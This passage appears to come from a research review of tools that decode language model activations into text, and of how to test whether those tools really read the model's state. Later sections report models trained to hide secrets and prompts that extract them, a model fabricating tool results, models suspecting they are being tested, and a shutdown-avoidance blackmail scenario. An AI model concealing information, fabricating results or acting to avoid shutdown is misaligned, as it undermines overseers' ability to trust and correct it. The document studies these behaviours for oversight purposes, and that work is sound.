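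This objective does not require readable text. The two models could score just as well using a private code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a description need not relate to the activation's content at all.

**The warm start.** They first initialized both models as plain copies of the target, but training was unstable and the verbalizer produced nonsense. They attribute this to the verbalizer never having received a later-layer activation as a token embedding. Like failures of Patchscopes and SelfIE, this result doesn't rule out that the untrained model could interpret activations in a more suitable format.

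To fix this, the researchers added a round of supervised training before the main one. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and gave each cut-off passage to Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage on Korean history breaks off mid-name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude noted, among other things, that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed before a new clause can begin.

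The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training alone typically brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

Claude wrote the summaries without seeing the activations, guessing from the text what another model would be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. At least one effect is visible, since the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists through all later training.

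The main stage uses reinforcement learning, without the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer generates several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. The training algorithm then makes the verbalizer more likely to generate descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions than the rest of the group. Meanwhile, the reconstructor continues supervised training on the new descriptions.

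The fraction of variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. With Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 chip-hours. Training an oracle for a model of that size would probably take far less compute. The trained autoencoder can at least be reused, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an autoencoder trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in variance explained.

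A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* credits this penalty and the warm start, rather than the reconstruction objective, with keeping the descriptions in fluent English. Early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this. In some runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained rose.

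With the warm start, the descriptions seem to carry information mostly through their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly. But the descriptions still contained false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Better reconstruction also doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the recipe on Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions at intervals. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, some scores declined while the reconstruction reward kept rising, including the score on a test of the period in which a book was written. They suggest that such information may contribute little to the reconstruction, so the descriptions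 leave it out in favor of other details. A verbalizer could also satisfy the objective by repeating the source text word for word, although the length limit prevents this for long passages.

A short final training phase reduced the number of false claims the decoder made. In this phase, another model rewards statements it can verify and penalizes those it can show to be false. This brings back labels based on the text, which the reconstruction objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

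Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the reconstruction stage contributes to a general ability to interpret activations. They took verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 from several points in training and fine-tuned them on the LatentQA data to answer questions. All of them beat a copy of Opus that had received only the question-and-answer training. But the verbalizer that had been through only the warm start before fine-tuning sometimes beat the ones that had been through reinforcement learning. A decoder that had first practised reproducing the preceding text was often competitive too, and took less compute to train. However, it could overlearn that task, and after two or three million such examples it ignored the question on one of the tests and tried to recite the text instead.

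### What counts as a right answer

None of the three recipes uses the target's statements about itself as the right answer. Most of the labels don't depend on the target's internal state at all. Suppose that the target misunderstands a text, for instance by taking a sarcastic review for praise, or that it disregards an instruction:

| Training task | What counts as right | Does it change if the target misunderstands? |
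|---|---|---|
| LatentQA conversations | An answer that o1-preview wrote from the conversation | No |
| Classification | The label in a public dataset, or a wrong one swapped in to make a "No" | No |
| Context prediction | The neighbouring words of a web page or chat log | No |
| Autoencoder warm start | Claude's summary of the text | No |
| Autoencoder reinforcement learning | The activation itself | Yes |

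In the first four rows, training rewards the decoder for being right about the text, even where the target gets it wrong. This makes little difference on easy material, because a capable model rarely gets simple facts wrong. The correct answer is nearly always the target's answer too, which is probably why such labels work as well as they do. They are least reliable where the target misinterprets the text or doesn't follow its instructions, which is where an accurate description of its state would be especially valuable. The reconstruction reward depends on the target's state, but it scores the description as a whole and can't show whether any particular sentence is true.

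Newer training methods tie the labels more closely to the target model. Bauer and colleagues use questions about what the target model goes on to write. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate observer role to the target model and trains it to answer questions about the model's behaviour. For one part of the training data, the researchers sample five replies from the target to the same prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes questions and answers based on them. The observer has to answer before it sees any reply. If the target misunderstands the prompt, its replies change, which changes the correct answer. The labels still record what the model does, not what it reports when someone asks about its state.

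Training didn't reward these decoders for agreeing with the target's native self-reports, so when the two agree, the decoder hasn't simply learned to copy those reports. But they still aren't independent evidence, because a decoder usually starts as a copy of the target and may share its assumptions about how language models work and its habits in describing them. They can also agree because both correctly describe the text, which the target has in its context and the decoder has learned to recover from activations.

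## Can a decoder answer correctly without reading the model's state?

A decoder can often answer correctly through text inversion, in which it recovers what the input text was about and uses its own knowledge for the rest. Li and colleagues examined how much of the published success of Patchscopes and LatentQA this could explain.

### A benchmark that needs no activations

Both methods had done well on a benchmark of six kinds of fact, such as which company makes a product or which constellation a star belongs to. The target model processes a phrase about the subject, and the decoder must supply the missing fact. Li and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with an unmodified copy of the model that received the phrase and the question as ordinary text.

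The text-only model averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA decoder and well above Patchscopes at 0.38. The Patchscopes score rose to 0.49 when the runs were repeated in a different order, so it isn't very stable. With Ministral-8B, a model from another company, the text-only version scored 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The scoring slightly favoured the decoders, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and chat models tend to be wordy.

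This doesn't show that the decoders didn't use the target's state. Suppose the phrase is about New Zealand and the question is about its currency. The decoder and the target are copies of one model, so both have learned that New Zealand uses the dollar. The target may have retrieved the currency while processing the phrase, and the decoder could then have read it from the activations. Or the decoder may have read only the country from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, which would give the same benchmark score.

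The second possibility requires that the text can be recovered from the activations, so Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations. Given the layer-15 activations for every token, this model reproduced unfamiliar phrases almost word for word. Given a single activation, it usually kept the structure but got the details wrong. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

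They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, together with the question. With reconstructions from all the activations, it again averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact. With reconstructions from a single activation, it averaged about 0.31 using the better of two reconstruction models. That is below the Patchscopes score of 0.38, but Patchscopes gets one attempt per receiving layer. With one source layer and one receiving layer, Patchscopes averages only about 0.10.

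Text inversion is therefore enough to produce LatentQA's average score on this benchmark. The decoders may still work in some other way, but testing this requires questions that can't be answered from the text.

### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues created such questions by teaching the target model facts about fictional people. Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each of 72 people a country and five favourites: a food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game. They fine-tuned the target on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. The target then processed only "My name is" and the person's name, and a decoder that had never seen the biographies had to supply the facts.

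There are three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so a model can guess many of them from stereotypes. The shuffled version assigns the same facts to different people. In the last version, the names and the facts are all invented. The scores below are for the country question with Llama:

| Version | Example of a person | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
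| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the invented version, both decoders scored 0.00 on the other five questions as well. The few better scores on the shuffled version were for Patchscopes on sports and board games, and were probably lucky guesses.

Li and colleagues also compared the answers from the shuffled version with the original facts, which this target had never been taught. LatentQA's country answers matched the original facts 94% of the time and the taught facts 3% of the time. It had evidently recovered the name and inferred a country from it.

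The results for Ministral show that a text-only comparison can be misleading. On the original version, LatentQA got every country right and the text-only model scored 0.03, but on the shuffled version LatentQA's score fell to 0.01. The gap on the original version was therefore not good evidence that LatentQA had read the facts from the activations. The text-only model had done badly mainly because it refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on chat, so its score was a poor measure of what a model could guess from the name.

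The decoder may have scored zero on the invented version because it couldn't read the facts or because the activations didn't contain them. The target model had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues gave it the start of a sentence about a person, it completed between 50% and 92% of them correctly, depending on the kind of fact. But a model that processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna" has no particular need to retrieve his favourite board game, and may retrieve it only when someone asks.

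To check, they made a larger invented dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question, which gave them enough examples to train linear probes. The probes averaged about 25% accuracy on people held out of training, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten equally common answers. So the activations probably contained some of the facts, but perhaps not many in an easily extracted form.

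Next, Li and colleagues taught the decoder facts about 160 of these people before training it to interpret activations. On the other 40, LatentQA now averaged about 0.24 and Patchscopes about 0.35. They also applied the same decoders to a target that had never learned anything about the invented people, and the averages were about 0.27 and 0.37. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses among ten options, but none can have come from the target. A score of 0.24 with an informed target is therefore weak evidence that the decoder read anything, which also weakens the case that a decoder needs to be familiar with a subject before it can read facts about it.

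One of their smaller experiments is more favourable to the decoders. The target had learned the shuffled facts, and its prompt listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is". The decoder had learned the same names but with the original facts. It produced part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases, reaching that rate only with activations from the last few layers. With a target that had learned the original facts, the same decoder never produced any part of the name. The difference must come from the activations, although by the last layers the target is about to output the name anyway. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the choice of prompt and to the parameters that the two models share.

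### Better results with activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the PersonaQA test with their oracles, which they had trained on far more varied data than LatentQA. The original dataset wasn't public, so they made their own shuffled version with 100 people. They fine-tuned three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5 on it, and gave the oracles the activations from "My name is" followed by a name.

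For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training mixture. For Haiku it was 35%, and the different training mixtures all gave about the same accuracy, so the extra training data doesn't explain why it was higher than for the open models. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the oracles extract some information that exists only in the target's weights and never appears in the text. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because a trained decoder may have become better at producing a short, popular answer. Shuffling removes the connection between a name and a country but doesn't change which answers are popular. Running the same oracles on the models before they learned the facts would show how many of the correct answers were guesses.

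When Karvonen and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models the same open questions in plain text, the models got more than 80% right. In this test, asking the model works much better than decoding its activations. The questions are about other people, so the answers are self-reports only in the sense that the model reports what it has learned. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the model can recall a fact once it sees the question, whereas the oracle receives activations from before the question was asked.

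The fine-tuned models also did poorly on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey, scoring about 55%, close to chance. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may be able to access information that the model itself can't easily use in this format. The oracles were also trained on hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no questions, which probably helped. But practice with the format alone shouldn't get a decoder above 50% when half the correct answers are "yes", so the oracles' results here may be better evidence that they read the model's state than the 14% on open questions.

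Nobody knows what a perfect decoder would score here. Many answers applied to only three to five people, too few to train a probe. The only comparison is the 25% that Li and colleagues' probes reached on different data. A score of 14% is respectable if the activations contain only a quarter of the facts, but poor if they contain most of them.

### Tests where the nearby text doesn't help

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on questions that a safety researcher might ask. On the three tasks where recovering the text couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance.

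In one task, the target had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any working. The oracle had to predict the answer from the activations just before the answer. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers, often 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

Another task used cases where a hint about the user's preference changed the target's answer, while its written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning written without the hint. Even with activations from the whole reply, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.77 on its own training examples. It would probably score lower on new ones, so it is unclear how much the oracle missed.

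The third task kept the words the same and changed the situation. The target worked on problems that either included all the necessary information or left some of it out. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in both conditions. If the oracle relied on the target's state, its answers should often have differed between the two conditions. Instead, it gave the same verdict on whether information was missing for 53 of the 54 fragments. It never identified what was missing, and claimed that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

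The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model suddenly changes course during long reasoning. About 10% of their explanations were specific and correct. After the researchers removed the cases that another model could explain from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In 15 examples, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, without changing the tokens the oracle saw. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. For instance, its explanation changed from algebraic identities to checking the last digit after the phrase "units digit" appeared there. The activations contained information about the earlier text, but the oracle may not have picked up anything about the model's reasons.

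Knowledge that the decoder already has can cause the same confusion as text inversion. Qwen3 models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, but they often give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle made from Qwen3 has learned about them too. When the researchers asked it about the persecution of Falun Gong or the Tiananmen Square massacre, it sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened its own refusals. If the researchers had tested it only with activations, they could easily have concluded that it was reading hidden knowledge from the target.

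Some results were positive, mostly on tasks closer to the oracles' training. In one test, the researchers injected a vector associated with pirates while the target generated text. At low strength, the text hardly changed, and a language model that read it noticed nothing unusual. The oracle still detected the injection, so here it must have read something from the activations that it couldn't have got from the text.

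### Fluent answers and uncertain ones

In another experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B competition mathematics problems and required it to answer immediately. They then asked an oracle to describe how the model had reached its answer. When they supplied the activations from the words of the problem, the oracle could reliably write a convincing chain of reasoning that led to the correct solution. But it did this about as often when the model's own answer was badly wrong. Most likely, the oracle reconstructed the problem and solved it itself. In such cases, a researcher who looked only at problems the model got right would find that the description matched the behavior perfectly.

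Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong. They didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, so a user can't tell from the wording whether an answer is a guess or a clear reading of the model's state. With a calibrated decoder, answers given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time.

The oracles' answers can also be too vague to check. On 77 questions about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, a language model judged about half of the answers to be vague or generic. Asking for details doesn't necessarily help, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles then confidently make up specifics.

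A decoder can take its answer from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues took activations from a phrase about a New Zealand coin and gave the LatentQA decoder a prompt stating that the official currency must be the shekel. The output was "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." When the prompt suggested more tentatively that the currency might be the forint, the decoder's output corrected this to the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless changes in wording sometimes made a large difference, although on average they lowered the decoder's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

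Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble when they fine-tuned decoders on the LatentQA questions. Simple rewording raised or lowered test scores by up to ten percentage points. In one case, the target had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks, but the decoder invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. They argue that a description produced without a question is stronger evidence, because the decoder has no cue to build a plausible answer around. For example, if an autoencoder mentions Russian while the target processes an English message, it did not get the idea from a question.

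### A decoder can read a word and still not say it

When a decoder fails to name something, the decoder itself can also be the cause. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five hidden words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained separate oracles on activations from these models and from the original model.

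Oracles did worse when they were trained on a model with a hidden word instead of on the original model. In the clearest case, where the target models had trained only on Taboo and readily gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Accuracy was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles. The failure seems to arise in their middle and late layers, as they turn their input into an answer.

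A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly every activation during training but was almost never part of the right answer, so ignoring it would have been a good strategy. With target models that strictly refused to discuss their word, all the oracles did worse and their results differed less.

Text inversion alone doesn't explain the 94%, because the original oracle also did well when the model that gave hints was told to produce uninformative text. Some of the target's replies did, however, contain hints that an oracle could have used to solve the riddle.

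The result suggests a risk in adapting a decoder to a suspect model by training it on that model's activations. If the model constantly represents a hidden goal, the decoder might learn to leave that goal out. The experiment used only five words and one model, so it is too early to say how common this problem is.

### False descriptions that still rebuild the activation

The reconstruction objective gives natural language autoencoders a reason to use what they read, but it doesn't ensure that their descriptions are true.

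Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this for Claude Opus 4.6 by having a smaller Claude model split descriptions into individual claims and compare them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% for claims about specific details, such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

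Two signs give partial evidence that a claim is true. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more often correct. Deleting a true claim also worsens the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle whether a single claim is true. Both signs were checked only on claims about the text. Nobody can look up the right answer for a claim about what the model was planning or suspecting, and the error rate for those claims may be different.

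The first stage of an autoencoder's training uses summaries written by Claude. To test what happens when these summaries are false, researchers later trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false but related to the text. In one false summary, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

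| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder ended up almost as good at reconstruction, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. Its decoder must have read a great deal from the activations, or the reconstruction would have failed, but it didn't express this information in true statements. Reinforcement learning also made the normal decoder less truthful, and the reconstruction scores didn't reveal this.

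One reason may be that Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was false, and this word matters greatly for the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have differed systematically from text to text, in which case the second model could learn what each kind of falsehood indicated.

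Training did remove useless material. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's summaries, the decoder initially copied it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. False statements that vary with the text are harder to remove because they can carry information.

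Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the researchers used a fifth of the usual number of documents. Even their normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although the Opus autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score, about 0.61. The false-summary result may therefore exaggerate the problem for larger models, but it does show that a high reconstruction score is not evidence that the words are true.

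A description that looks true may just be a good guess. On the competition problems, researchers compared the autoencoder's descriptions for Gemma-3-27B with descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented from the problem statement alone. The autoencoder's second model could rebuild the activation as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real one, but it usually did worse with a single invented description. On the easiest 123 problems, the real descriptions contained at least a hint of a suitable calculation in 76% of cases where Gemma was right, but only 14% where it was wrong. This could mean that Gemma calculated something recognizable only when it succeeded. We would also expect this gap if the decoder had recovered parts of the problem and the answer and filled in the steps between them, since a correct answer is easier to explain.

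### What a fair test has to control for

No single control rules out every way of getting the right answer, and most of them can mislead if used alone:

| Control | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Give the text and question to a model without activations | Questions that the text can answer | The model may fail because it refuses or is too wordy |
| Ask the decoder without activations | Answers from its own knowledge or from the question | It can't reveal text inversion, which needs activations |
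| Teach the target shuffled or invented facts | Answers from knowledge shared with the target | A score of zero may mean that the activations lack the facts |
| Use a target that never learned the facts | Lucky guesses and facts supplied by the decoder | It can't show whether the decoder would read the facts if they were there |
| Keep the words the same and change the earlier context | Dependence on the words alone | The decoder may recover the earlier words instead of the state |
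| Test the decoder on hidden words or goals that the experimenter has planted | Blind spots for those words or goals | Blind spots for others remain |

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve. The text-only model should also get as many attempts as the decoder and enough tokens to finish its answer. When a decoder fails to find information, a probe can help establish whether the activations contained it, provided the researchers test the probe on new examples.

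Li and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would collect inputs that the target and the decoder answer differently on their own, then give the decoder the target's activations and see whether it switches to the target's answer. Neither shared knowledge nor recovering the text from the activations could explain a switch, because the decoder answers differently when it reads that text itself. Cases where the target is wrong would be especially useful, since a decoder that solves the problem itself would usually answer correctly. The decoder would also need to give the same wrong answer as the target, because any change to its input might change its answer.

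## Who answers better, the decoder or the model itself?

Which one answers better depends heavily on how researchers ask the model. On PersonaQA, a set of made-up biographies, asking the model plain, open-ended questions worked much better than decoding its activations. The decoder does better in other comparisons, but often the model had been trained not to reveal the answer, or researchers had not asked it the question.

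### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the decoder and the model to answer the same question. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B has to look something up with a tool that doesn't work. They kept the cases where it makes up a result without admitting it. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes contain phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model represents the result as fake. The decoder has revealed something that the model left out, but nobody asked the model whether the records were real.

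Researchers should also put comparable effort into the decoder and the model. If they write several questions for the decoder and keep the one that works best, they should do the same for the model. Training the decoder on the task itself gives it a further advantage.

The comparison also requires knowing the right answer, which is hard to arrange without spoiling the comparison in another way. If the answer is a fact about the text, a good reader can often work it out without looking inside the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that, on its definition, secrets added by fine-tuning are the only area where a reader of activations can beat a reader of the transcript. But researchers usually train the model to hide such secrets, so its ordinary answers are a poor guide to what it could say. For beliefs that arise on their own, such as a suspicion of being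 tested, researchers have no known answer to check against, although *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that these are the states the tools are meant to catch.

### Facts about a text that a small model fails to report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that a model picks up from a text but can't or won't state, and chose a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. All of these help predict the next word, but developers probably don't train assistants to talk about them. The test used 901 blog posts from three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 essays by writers who each had one of nine native languages. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away.

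Qwen3-8B answered each question once after reading the text and once after reading only an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. There were 32 to 64 short descriptions per text, eight for each of four to eight random positions. The researchers repeated this with 32 wordings of the question, and for almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

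This is a good design because the same model answers the same question both times, the 32 wordings mean the result can't come from one badly chosen prompt, and nobody had trained Qwen to hide the answers. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has latent knowledge of the attributes, meaning that it recognizes them but can't report them.

The descriptions may have helped for other reasons, though. The decoder's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet remarked that a passage was in an eighteenth-century style, the decoder could learn to attach that label to the corresponding activations. The activations would then contain the information, but the decoder would have learned from the summaries to express it as "eighteenth century". However, the scores rose sharply in the early rounds of reinforcement learning, which used no summaries, so Sonnet's labels may not be the full explanation.

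The effort was also unequal, because Qwen had to judge the text directly in one condition and could draw on dozens of written remarks about it in the other. A closer match would let Qwen write the same number of remarks before answering.

Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the texts contained the information and Qwen judged it poorly. That is consistent with the claim that only hidden facts can give a reader of activations an advantage, because the claim is about what a transcript contains, not what a weak reader gets out of it. Bazzani and Mossing expect their result to hold only for models at roughly Qwen3-8B's level. For stronger models, researchers would need to find other attributes that the model can't report. Opus's success isn't evidence of self-knowledge, since it could judge the age of a text the same way whether or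 not its own activations were at issue.

The decoder's score for judging blog authors' ages stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Giving the decoder activations from 28 layers didn't help, and neither did adding information from earlier positions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little about age. Opus was also much worse at judging age than at judging period or native language, so the posts may contain few clues to age.

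The same was true of a test about misleading hints. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right option, and then one with the square next to a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge decided from the autoencoder's description whether the square had caused the error. The right answer depends on what Qwen would have chosen without the square, and its activations may not contain that information. Bazzani and Mossing cite experiments in which several decoding methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. A model asked such a question about itself would presumably face the same difficulty.

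### Models trained to keep a secret

Besides the Taboo models and the ones that assume the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues built a third kind of model with a secret, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to follow hidden instructions. Each of its prompts contains an ordinary request and an extra instruction in Base64, a standard way to encode text as a string of letters and digits. The extra instruction might be to answer in Polish or to use exactly three sentences. The model learned from 43,000 examples to follow both without revealing or decoding the hidden one.

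The model even follows encoded instructions it wasn't trained on. Like the Taboo and gender models, it uses its secret but has learned not to reveal it, so a refusal or denial doesn't show that it's unable to.

The researchers therefore tried other ways of asking. They wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, beginning with "Yes, it's:". They tried the second method because the model may have learned secrecy only for its role as the assistant. A smaller model then read the output and guessed the secret. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender, so these models were able to put those secrets into words.

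Almost none of the methods got the Taboo models to reveal their secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning, which strongly suppresses that particular English word. The success rate improved notably when they combined these methods with a request for the word in another language. Adding random noise to the activations also helped. These results are good evidence that the Taboo models can also retrieve the word internally, and that training blocked the last step of producing it.

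Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on the same models. The table compares the oracles with completed openings and with the best earlier white-box methods, which are methods that look inside the model:

| Secret | Model completes a given opening | Best earlier white-box method | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Rarely works in English | 4% | 21% |
| Hidden instruction | Over 90% | 52% | 59% |
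| User's gender | Over 90% | Below the oracle | At least as good as completed openings |

The oracle is clearly useful for the secret word, although it fails about four times out of five. For the hidden instruction, the model itself does much better when someone writes the start of its reply.

The gap between 4% and 21% may exaggerate the oracle's advantage over earlier methods. With those methods, a model with 4 billion parameters had to guess the secret from lists of words or descriptions of features. The oracle, a trained copy of the 9-billion-parameter target, gave the answer itself. The two figures also may not cover the same cases, because Cywiński and colleagues averaged their scores over only three secret words, while Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20 models.

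Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. This is modest tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues also tuned their methods on validation prompts. For the hidden instruction, GPT-4.1 extracted a short phrase from the oracle's conversational answers because the scoring required one.

Another difference would remain even if both methods received equal effort. An opening such as "My secret is:" pushes the model to retrieve its secret, whereas the oracle reads activations from a demand that the model can refuse without retrieving anything. The oracle may therefore do worse partly because the activations it reads contain less information about the secret.

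*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* does not ask the model for its secret. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-word model on neutral prompts, and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the 20 secret-word versions of each of four models, at least some of the descriptions contained the secret word. The positions that worked best often came before the user's message, so the word could be read before the user had asked anything. Some of these successes mean little, because a control showed that the autoencoder often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for every model, whatever its secret.

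The researchers then rewarded the autoencoder for naming the secrets of six models. On models it hadn't seen in training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Comparing the decoder with the model's own answers would now be unfair, since the decoder has been trained on this task.

The paper also tests the methods on models that were not trained to hide anything. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An AI agent had to work out what the fine-tuning had taught them, and a grader scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 1.80 when it could only question the models, 2.67 when it had autoencoder descriptions but could not ask questions, and 3.18 when it had an activation oracle. A method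 that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and injected difference vectors did best, at 3.55.

Looking inside the model clearly helped here. But the questioning agent had only five prompts, and if none of them were about medicine or money, it had little chance of noticing the bad advice. Its score depends on how well it chose its questions, so the score isn't a good measure of what the models could report about themselves.

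### Suspicions of being tested

Developers simulate dangerous situations to test how a model behaves in them. If the model realizes that a situation is a test, its good behavior there may not carry over to real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each token. They counted the model as suspicious in a transcript if a grader found a sign of suspicion in any of the 50 descriptions.

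Counting a single hit in 50 tries as a positive result makes false alarms more likely, much as the any-layer rule did for Patchscopes. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 coding transcripts from real use. It flagged two, both conversations about designing tests, and the researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise level.

The readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of these the model's output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of the Claude app by people who had agreed to share their data.

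In one test, however, Opus stated its suspicion more often than the decoder found it. The test was a simulation where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Part of the reason is that the decoder sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even activations right next to the model's written suspicion gave descriptions that didn't mention it. A low reading from the decoder is therefore weak evidence that the model has no suspicion.

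High readings are also hard to verify. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, the readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests. We would expect this if the decoder picks up the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but also if the decoder recovers the text and recognizes a benchmark on its own, since the rewriting changes the text. Some descriptions even name the benchmark.

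Their other check is more convincing. They injected a vector associated with being tested, without changing the prompts, and the readings rose on all six tests they tried and fell when they pushed in the opposite direction. Text inversion doesn't easily explain this, although the injection may also have changed what the model wrote. The readings therefore seem to depend at least partly on how the model represents its situation. They caution that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure, and recommend using the readings only to compare tests or conditions.

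This work compares the decoder with what Opus mentions unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that one could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, but they give two reasons to prefer the decoder. Asking gives the model a chance to reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, and the model may not answer honestly. The concern about honesty is serious, but the decoder may also make inferences that the model had not made.

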